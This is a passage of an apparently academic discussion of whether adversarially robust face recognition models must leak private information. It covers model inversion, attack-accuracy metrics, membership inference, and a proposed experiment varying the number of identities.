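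A visible feature also doesn't necessarily identify anyone. Picking out one of the 530 people in FaceScrub takes about 9 bits of information, because $2^9 = 512$, while picking out one of eight billion takes about 33. A recognizer for FaceScrub could in principle use only coarse features, such as face shape, hairline and approximate age. Because photographs vary, it would need more than 9 bits to be reliable, but perhaps far fewer than 33. Inverting it would then produce a face that roughly resembles the target but also resembles millions of other people.

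Attack accuracy would miss this difference. The evaluator chooses among the same 530 people as the target model, so a coarse likeness that is enough for the target model may be enough for the evaluator too. A model that is accurate and robust because it relies on visible features therefore almost inevitably leaks by this measure. It might leak very little by a stricter one, such as whether someone could find the person in a collection of millions of photographs, so part of the dispute is about which harm to count.

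Developers could also train a robust network on public faces and add private people later through a final layer, much as Bu and Zhang did with CIFAR-10. This may keep private faces out of the rest of the network's weights, but for each person, the final layer still stores a list of weights that describes their face in terms of the network's features. Engstrom and colleagues showed that a robust network's features are easy to turn back into a picture, so attackers would probably target the final layer. A system that instead compares each face with a stored embedding has the same weakness, although its operator can encrypt the embeddings or delete one on request.

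Results on other privacy attacks offer some hope but are inconclusive. Hayes proved that adversarial training can lower the risk of membership inference in some cases, and the combined training in Thakkar and colleagues' study kept the attack's success near chance. Membership inference relies on what the model has memorized about individual images, which a developer can reduce without removing the features of a class. When the classes are not individual people, as in smile detection, robustness and privacy may conflict little, since a typical smiling face doesn't identify anyone.

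For face recognition, the most informative experiment would vary how much detail a robust model needs. Researchers could train equally robust models to tell apart 50, 500 and 5,000 people, invert them, and test whether independent recognition systems can use the reconstructions to find each target among a very large set of strangers. If the systems could identify targets only when the models had been trained on more people, the tradeoff would depend on the task, and a recognizer for a small group could be both robust and fairly private. If they could identify targets even from the smallest model's reconstructions, the case for an unavoidable tradeoff would be much stronger.
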